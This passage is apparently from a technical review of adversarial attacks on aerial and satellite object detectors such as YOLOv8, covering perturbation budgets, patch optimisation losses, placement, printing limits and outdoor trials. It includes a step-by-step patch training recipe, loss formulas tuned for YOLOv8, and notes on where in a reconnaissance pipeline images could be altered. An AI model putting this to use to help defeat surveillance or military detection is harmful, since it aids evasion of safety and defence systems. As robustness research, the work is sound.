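A raw score of 2 would drop to −7.6, and the confidence would drop from 0.88 to 0.0005. If each value instead moved two levels up or down at random, most of the changes would cancel out. With equal weights, the typical shift would be 0.00784 × 0.001 × √1,228,800, or about 0.009, roughly 1,100 times smaller than the 9.6-point drop.

If the attacker may change only a 32 × 32 pixel object, which has 3,072 values, the shift is 0.00784 × 0.001 × 3,072 ≈ 0.024, and the confidence stays at 0.88. The shift therefore depends on how many values the attacker can change. A patch makes up for its small area because there is no limit on how much each value can change. If those 3,072 values could each move by half the full range, the shift would be 1.5.

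Small targets may still be vulnerable despite this example, because a perturbation of the whole image also changes the ground around a vehicle, and the network uses those pixels too. Real weights are also far from equal, and a candidate box's score probably depends much more on pixels in and near the box than on distant ones. If the average weight on the object were 0.11 instead of 0.001, changing the object alone would shift the score by 2.65, just enough to push a box with a confidence of 0.82 below the threshold of 0.25.

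The effect may grow more slowly than the size of the image. Raising YOLOv8's input from 640 to 1280 pixels quadruples the number of values, which would also quadruple the shift if the weights stayed the same. But weights tend to be smaller in networks with more inputs. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many common designs, vulnerability to small changes grows with the square root of the number of values, so here it would only double. The proof applies to networks before training, and a trained detector may behave differently.

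### Noise, blur and compression

Overhead images also degrade without an attacker. Sensors add noise, movement and the atmosphere cause blur, and software compresses files to fit a limited radio link. Adli, Bujaković and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of YOLO models for object detection in remote sensing images*, trained seven YOLO models on clean aerial images from DOTA and tested them on 5,356 image tiles with four kinds of distortion, each at ten strengths. These are the results for YOLOv8m, averaged over the ten strengths:

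| Distortion | Range | mAP50 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality 50 down to 5 | 76.1% | 70.5% |
| JPEG2000 compression | Ratio 50 to 500 | 67.4% | 60.1% |
| Gaussian blur | Standard deviation 0.5 to 5 pixels | 64.0% | 56.6% |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation about 8 to 57 levels | 56.1% | 50.3% |

Even the weakest noise had a standard deviation of about 8 levels, more than the maximum change of 6 that Dai et al. allowed, and the strongest would be obvious to a viewer. YOLOv8m still found half of the objects on average, whereas ten steps of PGD left YOLOv4 with an mAP of 7.1%. The comparison is rough because the detectors and datasets differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Likewise, in the linear example, noise with a standard deviation of 57 levels would typically shift the score by 0.25, while an optimised change of two levels would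 shift it by 9.6.

Natural distortions also affect some classes more than others. In Adli and colleagues' tests, blur reduced detection most for small objects such as helicopters, ships and small vehicles. Strong noise had the most effect on large ones such as tennis courts and baseball diamonds, which YOLOv10m and YOLOv11m almost stopped detecting. By contrast, I-FGSM reduced YOLOv4's average precision to below 10% for every class in NWPU VHR-10, from small vehicles to running tracks.

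For all seven models, accuracy fell only slightly as JPEG quality dropped to 25, and steeply below that. Defenders therefore have some room to use compression against perturbations with only a modest loss of clean accuracy.

### Attacks built for remote-sensing detectors

Dai et al. suspected that attacks designed for everyday photographs used the wrong loss for aerial images. They added a loss term that stretches the longer side of each predicted box and shrinks the shorter one, so that the box no longer fits its object. They combined this term with I-FGSM and PGD and tested it on NWPU VHR-10 and DIOR, another set of aerial and satellite images. The attacker had full knowledge of the model. The attack took ten steps of one pixel level each and could change each pixel by at most 6 levels in total.

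| Detector and dataset | Clean mAP | I-FGSM | I-FGSM with deformation | PGD | PGD with deformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4, NWPU | 89.5% | 3.1% | 0.8% | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| YOLOv5s, NWPU | 90.4% | 7.1% | 6.6% | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| YOLOv4, DIOR | 71.7% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| YOLOv5m, DIOR | 73.1% | 5.0% | 2.8% | 6.9% | 4.6% |
| YOLOv5l, DIOR | 73.9% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.3% | 4.1% |

The standard attacks had already made these detectors useless, so the deformation term could improve on them only slightly. Some of its advantage may also come from tuning. Dai et al. tried many weights for the term and picked the best ones using the same images they report results on.

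In reconnaissance imagery, the new deformation term can weaken the attack. On YOLOv4, the average precision for vehicles was 0.3% under ordinary PGD but 8.8% with deformation. Dai et al. explain that in a crowded car park, a stretched box can overlap the neighbouring car and count as a correct detection of that car. Storage tanks, which also stand close together, showed the same pattern.

*AdvYOLO* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, deals with anchor-free detectors, including YOLOv8. It argues that an attack should not calculate its loss from the boxes that remain after NMS, because they give no gradient for the weaker candidates that NMS has deleted. Its dense-box loss instead compares every candidate box with every real object. For an image with 8,400 candidate boxes and 20 ships, this means 168,000 comparisons.

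The study tested seven YOLO models, each with a clean accuracy above 87%, on NWPU VHR-10 and on HRSC2016, a set of satellite images of ships in harbours. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 20 levels, over 25 steps of one level each. The study measured attack success as the relative loss of mAP rather than the share of objects missed. Plain I-FGSM reached about 99% success when the attacker knew the model, so a clean mAP of 87% would fall to about 0.9%. The same images lowered the mAP of other YOLO models by less than 25%.

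The new method is meant to close this gap by combining the dense-box loss with a purpose-built source model and two techniques that make perturbations less specific to one network. The average loss of mAP across the other models rose to 67.5% on NWPU VHR-10 and 90.7% on HRSC2016. A clean mAP of 87% would fall to about 28% and 8%, respectively.

These results depend on a large budget. On NWPU VHR-10, mAP fell by an average of 37.8% with a budget of 10 levels, 67.7% with 20 and 82.4% with 30. Image quality also fell, with structural similarity (where 1 means identical) at 0.62 for 10 levels and 0.44 for 30. Dai and colleagues argue that the complex backgrounds of aerial images make such changes harder to notice, but a change of 20 levels could well be visible on a smooth runway or calm water.

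Studies have produced conflicting results on whether larger models are safer. Pham and colleagues had to distort images more to defeat the larger versions of YOLOv8. Dai and colleagues found that the medium-sized YOLOv5 and YOLO11 were more vulnerable than the small ones to perturbations made on a different model. The two studies ran different tests, and neither result is a good reason for an operator to rely on model size for protection.

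### Where someone could alter the image

After the sensor records it, an image typically passes through the camera's processor, a compressor, a radio link, a ground station, a storage server, and software that resizes or tiles it, then reaches the detector. To add a perturbation, an attacker must be able to change the image somewhere along this route.

If the attacker alters the image early in the pipeline, later steps such as compression and resizing can weaken the perturbation. If a satellite scene is split into overlapping tiles, a pixel near the edge of one tile also appears at a different position in the next, so the change has to work in both. A perturbation added just before the detector arrives exactly as calculated, but someone with that much access could also delete boxes from the detector's output or swap the image for an old one. The main advantage of a perturbation is that the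 image still looks normal, so an analyst who later finds the missed vehicle may blame the miss on an ordinary error.

Computation time limits what an attacker can do with live video. Dai and colleagues needed 0.64 seconds per image on one graphics card. At that rate, 400 tiles of a stored satellite scene would take a little over four minutes, but one second of video at 30 frames per second would take 19 seconds. Chow and colleagues avoid the delay with a universal perturbation, which the attacker calculates once in advance and adds to every frame with almost no further computation.

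Cryptographic signing, an ordinary computer security measure, offers some protection here. If the camera signs each file and the ground software checks the signature, changing one pixel by a single level makes the check fail. Signing does not help if the attacker controls the camera's software or can alter the image after the check.

A patch requires different access, which is why *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* leaves patches out of its survey of digital attacks. A vehicle crew under an enemy drone can rarely change the drone's image files, but they can put a printed pattern on the vehicle's roof. The drone's camera will then record the pattern as part of a genuine image with a valid signature.

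## How adversarial patches are made and what they do

An adversarial patch is a computer-optimised pattern that fills one region of an image, such as a square on the roof of a vehicle. Unlike an FGSM or PGD perturbation, it replaces the pixels in its region, so they can take any value from 0 to 255 and people can see the patch. An attacker who alters image files can calculate a new perturbation for each one, but a printed patch stays the same when the drone turns or the light changes. It therefore usually has to work in many images.

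### Training one pattern on many images

Most aerial patches descend from a method that Thys and colleagues published in 2019 for hiding people from YOLOv2. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, adapted it to aircraft seen from above. Their training loop works like this:

1. Start with a square of random colours.
2. Take a batch of training images and paste the square onto every labelled aircraft, scaled to the aircraft's size, with a random rotation, some noise and a change in contrast.
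3. Run the detector and calculate a loss that is high when the detector still finds the aircraft.
4. Calculate the gradient of this loss for the patch's pixels only, and change them to lower the loss. The detector's weights stay fixed.
5. Go back to step 2 with the next batch.

The researchers went through 2,200 images 200 times, which took about 30 hours on one graphics card. An attacker can then use the same pattern on different types of aircraft without further computation.

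The random changes in step 2 are an example of expectation over transformation (EOT), which minimises the average loss over many images and viewing conditions:

minimise over p: E[ L( D( A(x, t(p)) ) ) ]

Here p is the patch, t a random transformation, A the step that pastes the patch into image x, D the detector, L the loss and E the average over images and transformations. Suppose one pattern lowers an aircraft's confidence to 0.05 when the aircraft points north but leaves it at 0.85 when it points east, south or west, for an average of 0.65. A pattern that gives 0.20 in all four directions has a lower average, and at a threshold of 0.25 it hides the aircraft in all of them.

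The transformations should match what the camera will see. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) lists usual ranges that include rotations of up to 15 degrees either way, which suits a person standing in front of a camera. A parked aircraft can point in any direction, so Adhikari and colleagues rotated their patches through the full circle. The finished patterns were mostly circular, probably because a circular pattern looks much the same at every rotation.

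It is less clear whether training with simulated weather helps. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, trained patches against a YOLOv3 model for cars seen from above, with and without artificial rain, snow, fog and similar effects. They concluded that weather did not help, because patches trained with it generally lowered the objectness score less. However, those patches lowered mAP more in all six digital comparisons. For a patch on the roof, mAP fell from 56.2% on clean images to 4.1% with weather training and 6.0% without. The two measures can disagree because lowering a score from 0.30 to 0.20 reduces it by only a third but hides the car at a threshold of 0.25.

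### Colours a printer can produce and details a camera can record

The loss usually has three parts:

L(p) = S(p) + a · NPS(p) + b · TV(p)

S is the detector's score for the object, NPS is the non-printability score and TV is the total variation. The weights a and b set how much NPS and TV matter. Woo and Lee set a to 0.01 and b to 2.5, as did Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*.

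The non-printability score measures how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest colour on a list of printable ones, and adds up the distances:

NPS(p) = Σ min |p(i,j) − c|, over all printable colours c

If the closest a printer can get to pure red (1, 0, 0) is a duller red (0.85, 0.10, 0.10), each pure red pixel adds 0.21 to the penalty. The optimisation therefore keeps pure red only where it lowers the detector's score enough to offset the penalty.

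Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(p) = Σ √[ (p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))² ]

In a 50 × 50 pixel patch where black is 0 and white is 1, a checkerboard of single pixels has a total variation of about 3,400, while one black half and one white half have a total variation of about 50. The penalty therefore favours large blotches over fine noise, which a distant camera would blur into grey. Woo and Lee's printed roof patch measures about 1.19 × 0.84 m. At 0.056 m per pixel, it would cover only 21 × 15 pixels, so the camera would lose any detail much finer than 6 cm.

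Fine detail does not reliably make a patch more effective in digital tests either. Lian and colleagues attacked ten aerial detectors with patches of 50 × 50 and 150 × 150 pixels. The sharper patch was clearly stronger against four detectors, clearly weaker against four, and almost the same against two.

An attacker can add further terms, for example to make the patch less conspicuous. Adhikari and colleagues penalised strong colours, and the duller patch was much less effective than the colourful one of the same size.

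### Rewriting the score for YOLOv8

For YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, S is usually the highest objectness score in the image. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes this choice as widely adopted. YOLOv8 has no objectness score, so the attacker needs a different S. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, trained patches on both types of detector. For YOLOv7 they minimised the highest objectness score, and for YOLOv8 the highest class score:

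S(p) = max z(i,c), over all candidates i and classes c

Here z is the raw score before the sigmoid. Using z rather than the confidence matters because the sigmoid is almost flat near 0 and 1. At a confidence of 0.99, a small change in z changes the confidence by only about a hundredth as much, so the gradient of the confidence would be weakest for the detections that are hardest to remove.

The maximum involves only one score at a time. If the two best boxes on a car have confidences of 0.82 and 0.74, training first lowers the 0.82. Once it drops below 0.74, the second box's score becomes the maximum, and training lowers that score instead. Over thousands of steps, this can suppress every candidate box on the car.

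Attack code written for YOLOv5 can optimize the wrong score on YOLOv8 without producing a visible error. For each candidate, YOLOv5 returns four box values, then objectness, then the class scores. YOLOv8 omits objectness, so code that takes the fifth value as objectness would read the score of the first class instead. In VisDrone the first class is "pedestrian", so a patch meant to hide cars would be trained to hide pedestrians.

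Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Design of Adversarial Attack Scheme Based on YOLOv8 Object Detector*, report that existing methods, designed mainly for earlier models, are ineffective against YOLOv8. They instead propose a patch that minimises YOLOv8's confidence output. The mismatch in the loss may partly explain why the existing methods are ineffective, although YOLOv8 differs from earlier models in other ways.

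The new loss has to cover every class, because lowering the score for one class, such as "aircraft", tends to raise another. Lian and colleagues left class scores out of their loss for this reason. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), which tested a YOLO model with objectness, patches trained to lower only the "car" score left objectness intact, and the detector still reported the cars under wrong labels. The same mislabeling can happen with YOLOv8 if the loss covers only one class, since an attacker has only class scores to work with.

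Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli (2024), in *TACO*, used a loss that adds up all 80 class scores of every relevant box instead of taking the maximum:

S = −Σ log(1 − s), over all classes and all boxes on the truck

As in a vanishing attack with an empty list of labels, confident detections dominate this sum. The difficult part was deciding which boxes are "on the truck". At first the researchers chose boxes by their IoU with the truck's true box. But a 20 × 20 pixel box in the middle of a 100 × 40 pixel truck has an IoU of only 0.10, so the loss ignored such boxes. The detector no longer reported the truck, but it reported apples and suitcases on the truck's surface. The researchers then switched to the share of each predicted box that lies on the truck, which is 100% for the small box, and the false detections disappeared.

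Their final pattern lowered YOLOv8x's average precision for the truck from 73% to 1%, while a texture of random pixels lowered it to 67%. This was a simulation with the camera 5 to 35 m away, and the pattern covered most of the truck's body. A single patch on the roof would cover much less area.

### Patches that create false detections

To make the detector report an object that is not there, the attacker raises a class score instead of lowering it. For YOLOv8, S becomes −z(i,c), where i is a candidate located on the patch and c is the class the attacker wants. Optimizing the patch to lower the loss raises this score until it passes the confidence threshold.

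*DPatch* (2018) used this idea on older detectors. In its targeted version, the training labels mark the patch's location as an object of the chosen class, and training adjusts the patch to lower the detector's ordinary loss. The detector then gives the grid cell containing the patch a higher confidence than cells with real objects. Adhikari and colleagues point out that DPatch was added digitally to the corner of an image and that its pixel values could fall outside the valid range, so it could not be printed.

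A patch can also create false detections by accident. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) trained patches that, when placed below a red traffic light, make the detector label it green. On two of their four datasets, the detector also missed lights and reported non-existent ones on the patch. The researchers added a loss term that penalises green pixels, which shrank the green blobs on the patch and reduced the false detections. If a patch is meant to hide an aircraft, a false "ship" detection on the wing could lead an analyst to open the image.

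### On the object, beside it or around it

Adhikari and colleagues compared several patch placements in digital tests on YOLOv2, using aircraft from the DOTA aerial images. They treated the detector's results on clean images as correct, so clean average precision is 100% by definition. They also tested random-noise patches with the same sizes and positions as the adversarial ones.

| Patch | Noise | Optimised | Difference |
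|---|---|---|---|
| On the aircraft, 4% of its box | 52.3% | 5.6% | 46.7 points |
| On the aircraft, 1% of its box | 94.0% | 37.8% | 56.2 points |
| Beside the aircraft, same size as the large patch | 99.0% | 83.3% | 15.7 points |

Noise alone caused about half the effect of the large patch, which appears to be the strongest. The small patch gained more from its pattern. The large patch was much weaker when placed beside the aircraft without covering any of it, but it still had some effect.

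A patch can work from outside an object because a detector also uses context. Deep layers combine information from an area much wider than the predicted box, and training images show aircraft mostly on aprons and cars mostly on roads. Context helps the detector find a car that is only 15 pixels long and has few features of its own, but it also means that changing the surroundings can change the car's score. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) describes patches that touched no object of interest but stopped YOLO from detecting a whole class. Limiting the detector's use of context during training made it more robust to these patches.

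Lian and colleagues found that the best placement depends on the detector. They optimised patches against aircraft detectors trained on DOTA and tested them digitally, again setting clean average precision to 100%. These are some of the results when the attacker knew the model:

| Detector | Noise on aircraft | Patch on aircraft | Patch outside aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2% | 6.3% | 20.7% |
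| YOLOv3 | 95.1% | 59.2% | 64.5% |
| YOLOv5n | 94.9% | 83.9% | 39.4% |
| YOLOv5m | 96.4% | 73.5% | 55.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4% | 32.9% | 30.3% |

The outside patch was stronger against all five sizes of YOLOv5. The study's headline result, a drop of 87.86 points, is the difference between the noise patch and the optimised patch on YOLOv2, so it excludes the effect of covering part of the aircraft. But YOLOv2 was the weakest detector tested. The equivalent drop for YOLOv5m was only 23 points, so results on YOLOv2 are a poor guide to newer models.

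Lian and colleagues ran no control with random noise for patches outside the aircraft because these patches do not cover any of it. Woo and Lee's results suggest that one is still needed. They placed patches on a car's roof, in three strips around the car, or in two strips at its sides, and compared them with random patterns in the same positions. All these results are from digital tests on YOLOv3, which had an mAP of 56.2% on clean images.

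| Placement | mAP, random | mAP, optimised | Objectness reduction, random | Objectness reduction, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 20.0% | 6.0% | 29.1% | 72.6% |
| Three strips | 27.3% | 7.5% | 20.7% | 85.5% |
| Two side strips | 39.7% | 10.9% | 15.7% | 67.4% |

Three strips with random patterns around the car halved mAP. Woo and Lee attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to the optimised patterns. Their objectness figures support this, but their mAP figures support it only for the two side strips. On the roof, the random pattern accounts for 36 of the 50 mAP points lost. The three strips lowered objectness most in the digital tests, but the roof patch worked better when Woo and Lee printed their patches.

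Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CBA*, took the use of context further by turning the ground around an aircraft into the patch. They cut the aircraft's outline out of the pattern and optimised only the pixels outside it. The patch can therefore be large and close to the aircraft without covering it, and their review of earlier work had linked both properties to stronger attacks. Attacking a real aircraft this way, however, would mean covering a large area of apron.

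Other researchers have tried to use less material. Adhikari and colleagues found that two small patches worked no better than one with a similar total area. *Spatially Adaptive and Distillation-Enhanced Mini-Patch Attacks for Remote Sensing Image Object Detection* (2025) chooses patch positions more carefully, using maps of the image regions that most affect the detector's output. It first trains large patches at these positions, then small ones to imitate their effect.

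Three small patches reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 88.3% on YOLOv5n with aerial images from the RSOD dataset. The method appears to optimise patches and positions for each image separately, which is easier than finding one pattern that works on all of them. *The Vanishing Truth Patch* (2026) aims to hide aircraft that appear at very different sizes, and reports high success on YOLOv3 and two sizes of YOLOv5.

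### YOLOv8 and military aircraft

Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Powered Object Detection in Low-Altitude Defense*, tested patches on YOLOv8. The study, from the Beijing Institute of Technology, used MAR20, a dataset of satellite images showing 20 types of military aircraft. They optimised the patches with a joint loss covering each object's class and location, aiming to cause both missed and false detections.

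The patches had an average attack success rate of 78.86% against the YOLOv8 models, which the researchers describe as significantly better than random noise. When they used a patch made for one size of YOLOv8 on another, the average was still above 65%. This is strong evidence that optimised patches can disrupt YOLOv8 on overhead images, at least in digital tests. The study's abstract doesn't define success, so it is harder to tell how many aircraft the models would miss.

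Suppose the detector finds 100 aircraft in clean images. With the patch, it misses 50 and gives another 29 the wrong type. The ASR is 79% if both errors count, but 50% if only missed aircraft count. The distinction matters in MAR20 because many of its 20 classes look alike, so a small change to the image may be enough to make the detector mistake one fighter for another.

The abstract also doesn't specify whether the random noise filled a patch of the same size or covered the whole image. If a noise patch of the same size made the detector fail on 10% of the aircraft, the net attack success would be about 69 percentage points, compared with only 34 if it made the detector fail on 45%. Both are plausible, because the effects of noise patches in Adhikari and colleagues' tests ranged from slight to very large.

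Even a size-matched noise patch may be too weak a control. Bayer and colleagues digitally covered parts of people in photographs with noise and with different shades of grey. Noise had a negligible effect on one dataset and a much larger effect on the other, while medium grey affected all 28 detectors. They suspect that the effect of grey is a side effect of training, because the software fills empty areas of training images with a similar shade. A plain grey tarpaulin would therefore be a useful extra control in tests of YOLOv8.

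The joint loss is a sensible choice. In Dimitriu and colleagues' simulation, the class loss alone cut YOLOv8x's average precision to 2.8%, and adding a term for box overlap lowered it to 1.9%. The extra term made a bigger difference on FCOS, a detector not used to make the pattern, where it lowered average precision from 44.0% to 25.9%. A similar effect may have helped the MAR20 patches work across model sizes. All sizes of YOLOv8 also share the same basic design, so success across them is weak evidence that the patches would work on other detectors.

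### Is YOLOv8 harder to fool than YOLOv7?

Pavlitska and colleagues attacked YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 with their traffic-light patches and found YOLOv7 slightly more vulnerable. They attribute this to YOLOv8's better data augmentation (random changes to the training images), improved optimisation and stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from relying too heavily on details of its training data. They give no figures for the gap and did not test these explanations separately, so the finding is weak evidence that YOLOv8 is safer.

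Pavlitska and colleagues tested a relabelling attack on ground-level images, where the attacker wants the detector to keep reporting the traffic light but give it the wrong label. Hiding an aircraft is a different task. YOLOv7 still has an objectness score, which gives an attacker a simpler way to hide objects, so the gap between YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 could be larger for vanishing attacks than for relabelling attacks.

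## What survives printing, altitude and weather

An attacker who optimises a patch on a computer must still print it and fix it to a vehicle, and the patch must then work in a photograph taken from above. Shrestha and colleagues name three physical limits on this: a printer can reproduce only some colours, a vehicle has limited flat surface, and a sensor at altitude records limited detail. They accounted for all three when optimising their decals, whereas most studies optimise a patch first and treat printing as secondary.

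### Measuring a printer's colours

The usual non-printability score compares a patch with a general list of printable colours, but each combination of printer and paper has its own range of colours, or gamut. Shrestha and colleagues measured theirs by printing a chart of 216 evenly spaced colours, scanning it and comparing each result with the colour they had requested. The median error was 14.4 on a scale where a difference of 1 is barely visible. The printed colours were also 46% less saturated on average.

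In simulation, the printer's duller palette weakened the attack on YOLOv8n but strengthened it on three of six models that label individual pixels. To find out why, the researchers optimised 11 more decals with different palettes and tested them on one of those models, SegFormer-B0. Neither the number of colours nor extra saturation explained the result. Three random palettes that matched the printer's in number of colours, lightness and saturation, but had different hues, gave success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%, compared with 15.1% for the printer's own palette.

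Each palette had only one optimisation run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. But the spread suggests that the particular hues matter. If so, results from one printer are a poor guide to results from another.

### The area a vehicle offers

A real decal has to lie on one flat panel, whereas in a digital test a square can be pasted across a truck's cab, the gap behind it and the cargo bed. Shrestha and colleagues simulated a 2 m decal, which is wider than a typical car (about 1.8 m). A sheet of A0 paper (1.19 × 0.84 m) fits on a car's roof but covers only about 12% of the car as seen from above.

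Small patches also seem to lose a larger share of their effect when the other limits apply. On SegFormer-B0, a 1.2 m decal succeeded on 4.2% of vehicles when its pixels could take any value, but on 0.1% when it had to use printable colours and coarse detail and stay close to an ordinary cargo marking. For a 2 m decal, the success rate fell from 26.5% to 12.7%.

A flat roof decal also looks shorter at an angle, appearing half as long from 60 degrees off the vertical as from directly above. Attack success on SegFormer-B0 fell from 28.9% within 10 degrees of the vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. The four detectors in the study, including YOLOv8n, showed no clear trend because few attacks on them succeeded at any angle.

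### Detail from a drone and from a satellite

Shrestha and colleagues express the loss of detail as

ρ = Rg / s

where R is the number of pattern elements across the decal, g the ground sample distance (GSD) and s the length of the decal's side in metres. The result, ρ, is the number of pattern elements that fall within the width of one image pixel. For a decal of 256 × 256 elements, 2 m on a side, photographed at 0.056 m per pixel, ρ is 7.2. Each image pixel then blends about 51 elements into one colour.

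Dividing R by ρ gives s / g, the number of image pixels across the decal. R cancels out, so printing the pattern more finely adds no detail that the camera can record.

| GSD | Example | ρ | Pixels across a 2 m decal | Pixels on an A0 sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.028 m | Drone at 20 m | 3.6 | 71 | 42 × 30 |
| 0.056 m | Drone at 40 m | 7.2 | 36 | 21 × 15 |
| 0.17 m | Drone at 120 m | 22 | 12 | 7 × 5 |
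| 0.30 m | Commercial satellite | 38 | 7 | 4 × 3 |

The drone altitudes apply to the wide-angle camera in the simulations, which records images 1,280 pixels wide. A longer lens would give a finer GSD from the same altitude, but shrinking the frame to YOLOv8's usual 640 pixels would halve the decal's width in pixels.

A camera needs at least two pixels to record one light and one dark stripe. The 2 m decal can therefore show about 18 pairs of stripes at 0.056 m per pixel, but only three in the satellite image at 0.3 m per pixel. To show as many in the satellite image, it would have to be almost 11 m wide. A decal that size might fit on an airfield apron or a ship's deck, but not on a truck.

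Patches on vehicles are mainly a threat to detection from low-flying drones. In a satellite image, a vehicle-sized patch is reduced to a few blocks of colour, so an optimised pattern can do little more than ordinary camouflage paint.

The simulations also show success falling with altitude. These are the results for SegFormer-B0 with the printable 2 m decal, seen from almost directly above:

| Altitude | Vehicles tested | Attack success rate |
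|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 68 | 69.1% |
| 30–40 m | 55 | 18.2% |
| 40–50 m | 60 | 6.7% |
| 50–63 m | 55 | 3.6% |

The detail limit probably explains only part of this. The researchers had smoothed the decal for the GSD at 40 m altitude, 0.056 m, so most of its detail should have survived at every lower altitude. Yet the largest drop came between the two lowest altitude bands. The tests used repeated views of only three vehicles, and results differed most between vehicles at the lowest altitudes. On the RetinaNet detector, the optimised decal did barely better than the unoptimised control at any altitude.

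### Simulated rain, snow and fog

Woo and Lee tested their patches digitally on images with random weather effects, including rain, snow, fog and changes in brightness. These effects alone lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 56.2% to 34.2%. What matters for the attack is how much further an optimised pattern lowers mAP than a random pattern in the same position. The table gives that difference for patches trained without weather effects:

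| Placement | Without weather | With weather |
|---|---|---|
| Roof | 14.0 points | 9.4 points |
| Three strips around the car | 19.8 points | 8.5 points |
| Two side strips | 28.8 points | 15.4 points |

Weather removed between a third and just over half of the optimised pattern's advantage. This helps an operator little, because the detector also misses more vehicles in bad weather without an attack.

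### Printed patches seen from 40 and 60 m

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues ran one of the first outdoor trials of printed patches against an overhead detector, a YOLOv3 model trained to find cars. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 m up, and a car park from a drone at 60 m. The patch on the car's roof was an A0 sheet of coated paper. In the side street, they also laid three printed strips, each 3.2 m long and 20 cm wide, on the ground around the car.

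The attackers had several advantages. They knew the detector completely, and they optimised separate patches for each site using hundreds of images taken there from the same height. They also scaled the patch in those images to roughly its real size.

Du and colleagues measured success with the objectness score ratio, the average objectness score with the patch divided by the average without it. A ratio of 0.25 means the patch cut the average score by three quarters.

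| Site and patch | Grey car | White car | Blue car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof, in sun | 0.251 | 0.285 | – |
| Side street, roof, in shade | 0.255 | 0.197 | – |
| Side street, roof, moving | 0.343 | 0.286 | – |
| Side street, strips, in sun | 0.429 | 0.748 | – |
| Car park, roof | 0.509 (sun) | 0.746 (sun) | 0.208 (shade) |

The side-street results imply that the roof patch would lower a car's clean score of 0.91 to between 0.18 and 0.31, well below the researchers' threshold of 0.5. But at a threshold of 0.25, the detector would still report the car in some of these conditions. The ratio is an average over many frames, so it does not directly show the share of frames in which the car disappeared.

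The car-park results are less convincing. The trial had no printed control, but Du and colleagues had tested random patterns digitally. In the car park, a random roof patch lowered objectness by 51%, equivalent to a ratio of about 0.49. The printed, optimised patches on the grey and white cars did no better. The blue car's objectness fell much more, but the car was in the shade and had lower scores to begin with, so the patch may not account for the whole drop. On the side street, random roof patches lowered objectness by only 29% in the digital test, so the printed patches there clearly did more than a random pattern would be expected to.

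Woo and Lee report the same outdoor ratios and total frame counts as Du and colleagues, whom their results table cites, so the two papers provide evidence from one outdoor trial. In both papers, the best placement differed between digital and outdoor tests. Strips around the car worked best digitally, lowering objectness by 85.51% in Woo and Lee's tests, but the roof patch worked better outdoors. On the side street, the patch's ratios were 0.197 to 0.343, compared with 0.429 and 0.748 for the strips.

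Woo and Lee suggest that strips on the ground are more sensitive to small placement errors and changes in viewpoint, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. This is plausible, but the outdoor comparison covers only two cars.

### A desert trial in which every patch failed

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a very different result. Researchers at Georgetown University and the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation, tested printed patches in the Californian desert. A drone followed a Jeep and recorded 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet (122 m). The researchers fixed patches to the Jeep's roof and laid others along its route. The largest patches were 4 feet (1.22 m) square.

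The attack targeted four versions of Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them. One version was trained only on everyday photographs, and the other three were trained further on satellite, aircraft or drone images. The patches worked well in digital tests. On the drone-trained version, the larger patch cut mAP from 0.71 to 0.02, while an unoptimised patch of the same size had no effect.

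In the desert, the researchers found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. To rule out a printing mistake, they photographed the patches up close with a phone, and the detector again reported many false objects on them. They also pasted a patch digitally into a desert image, and the patch worked there.

Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale was the main problem. They had optimised the patch at 160 × 160 pixels for satellite images, where it would be a square 48 m wide at 0.3 m per pixel, but they printed it about 40 times smaller. If the drone's camera had the same field of view as the one in Shrestha and colleagues' simulations, the printed patch would be only about 11 pixels wide in a standard high-definition frame taken from 122 m. In one of Hartnett and colleagues' digital examples, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its original size cancelled its effect.

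Scale may not fully explain the failures, because patches on the Jeep also failed in close-up shots, where they covered many more pixels. The desert sun caused glare, and the moving Jeep raised dust. The team trained only one patch with random changes of size, which did no better, and trained none with random rotation or lighting.

### Decals on model vehicles

Shrestha and colleagues tested their printable decal on two die-cast model vehicles. A 1:25 scale model seen from 1.6 m fills as many pixels in a photograph as the real vehicle seen from 40 m. They photographed each model with and without the decal from the same position, under three kinds of lighting, and calculated the equivalent altitude from the model's known length.

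Of 24 pairs of photographs, 21 corresponded to altitudes within the simulated range of 19 to 63 m. In all 21 pairs, RetinaNet detected the vehicle both with and without the decal.

Zero successes in 21 attempts does not prove that the true success rate is zero. If each attempt had a probability p of success, the probability of 21 failures in a row would be (1 − p)²¹. The researchers calculated the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

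1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

The printed decal failed 21 times in a row, so its success rate was no higher than 13.3%, with 95% confidence. This is a loose bound. In the full simulation, the same decal succeeded against RetinaNet on 5.1% of vehicles. At that rate, 21 failures in a row would happen about a third of the time, so the printed decal may have worked as well as the simulated one.

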